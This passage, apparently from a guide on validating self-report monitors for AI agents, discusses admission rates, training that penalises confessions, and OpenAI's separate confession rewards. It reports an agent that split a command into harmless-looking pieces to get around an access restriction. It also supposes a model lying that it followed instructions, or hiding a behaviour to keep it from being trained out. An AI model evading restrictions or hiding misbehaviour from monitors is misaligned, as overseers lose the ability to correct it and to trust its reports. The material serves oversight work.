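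If a model admits fewer cases of misbehaviour after training, the number of admissions alone can't show whether it misbehaves less often or admits a smaller share of what it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 sessions and admits it in 60, then admits only 30 cases after training. It might now misbehave in 50 sessions and still admit 60% of them, or misbehave in 100 and admit 30%. If the external monitor has 50 confirmed cases from before the training and 50 from after it, the model should have admitted about 30 of the earlier cases. It should also have admitted about 30 of the later ones if it misbehaves less often, but only about 15 if its admission rate has fallen.

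A team can penalise admissions without meaning to. If it trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest admissions, it selects for failing to report misbehaviour as well as for behaving well. Removing every session with an admission from the next round's training data has the same effect, because the model then sees no examples of misbehaviour followed by an admission.

OpenAI responded by rewarding confessions separately from answers, so that the model was not penalised in training for an admission. According to OpenAI, the judge scoring the confessions did not need to know whether the model had really complied. The judge rewarded accounts backed by evidence, because OpenAI assumed that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that convinces a judge.

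That assumption is weakest when a capable model could tell a simple lie, such as that it followed every instruction. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it used relatively little training data and computing power. Separate rewards also can't help when the model doesn't realise it made a mistake. Even with separate rewards, a model that wanted to keep a behaviour would have a reason to hide it if developers later used confessions to find that behaviour and train it out.

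Developers can sometimes remove the cause of misbehaviour without training against the report. OpenAI's external monitor once flagged an agent that tried several ways around an access restriction, including splitting a command into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI found that the wording of its prompt had encouraged this, and changed the wording. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

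### What to record and when to validate again

An operator should record the following figures separately for each model version and kind of task:

- the number of sessions monitored, the number left uncovered, and the number of alarms
- the reviewers' verdicts on the alarms, including how many planted alarms they dismissed
- how many silent sessions reviewers audited, how they chose them, and how many misses they found, even if there were none
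- how many planted sessions led to misbehaviour, and how many of those the model reported
- the confirmed cases found by self-reports, by the external monitor and by both

*Not in My Backyard* (2025), which uses language models to track prejudice against homeless people, requires a new audit after any change to the model, the prompt or the categories, and at least every quarter when the labels feed public dashboards. For a self-report monitor, these changes should trigger a new validation:

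- a new model version or any further training, especially training that used the model's admissions
- a change to the system prompt, the question, the threshold or the tools available to the agent
- a new kind of task or a new group of users
- a rise or fall in the alarm rate that chance can't explain
- a drop in the share of planted sessions, or of the external monitor's confirmed cases, that the model admits
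- a serious incident that the model did not report
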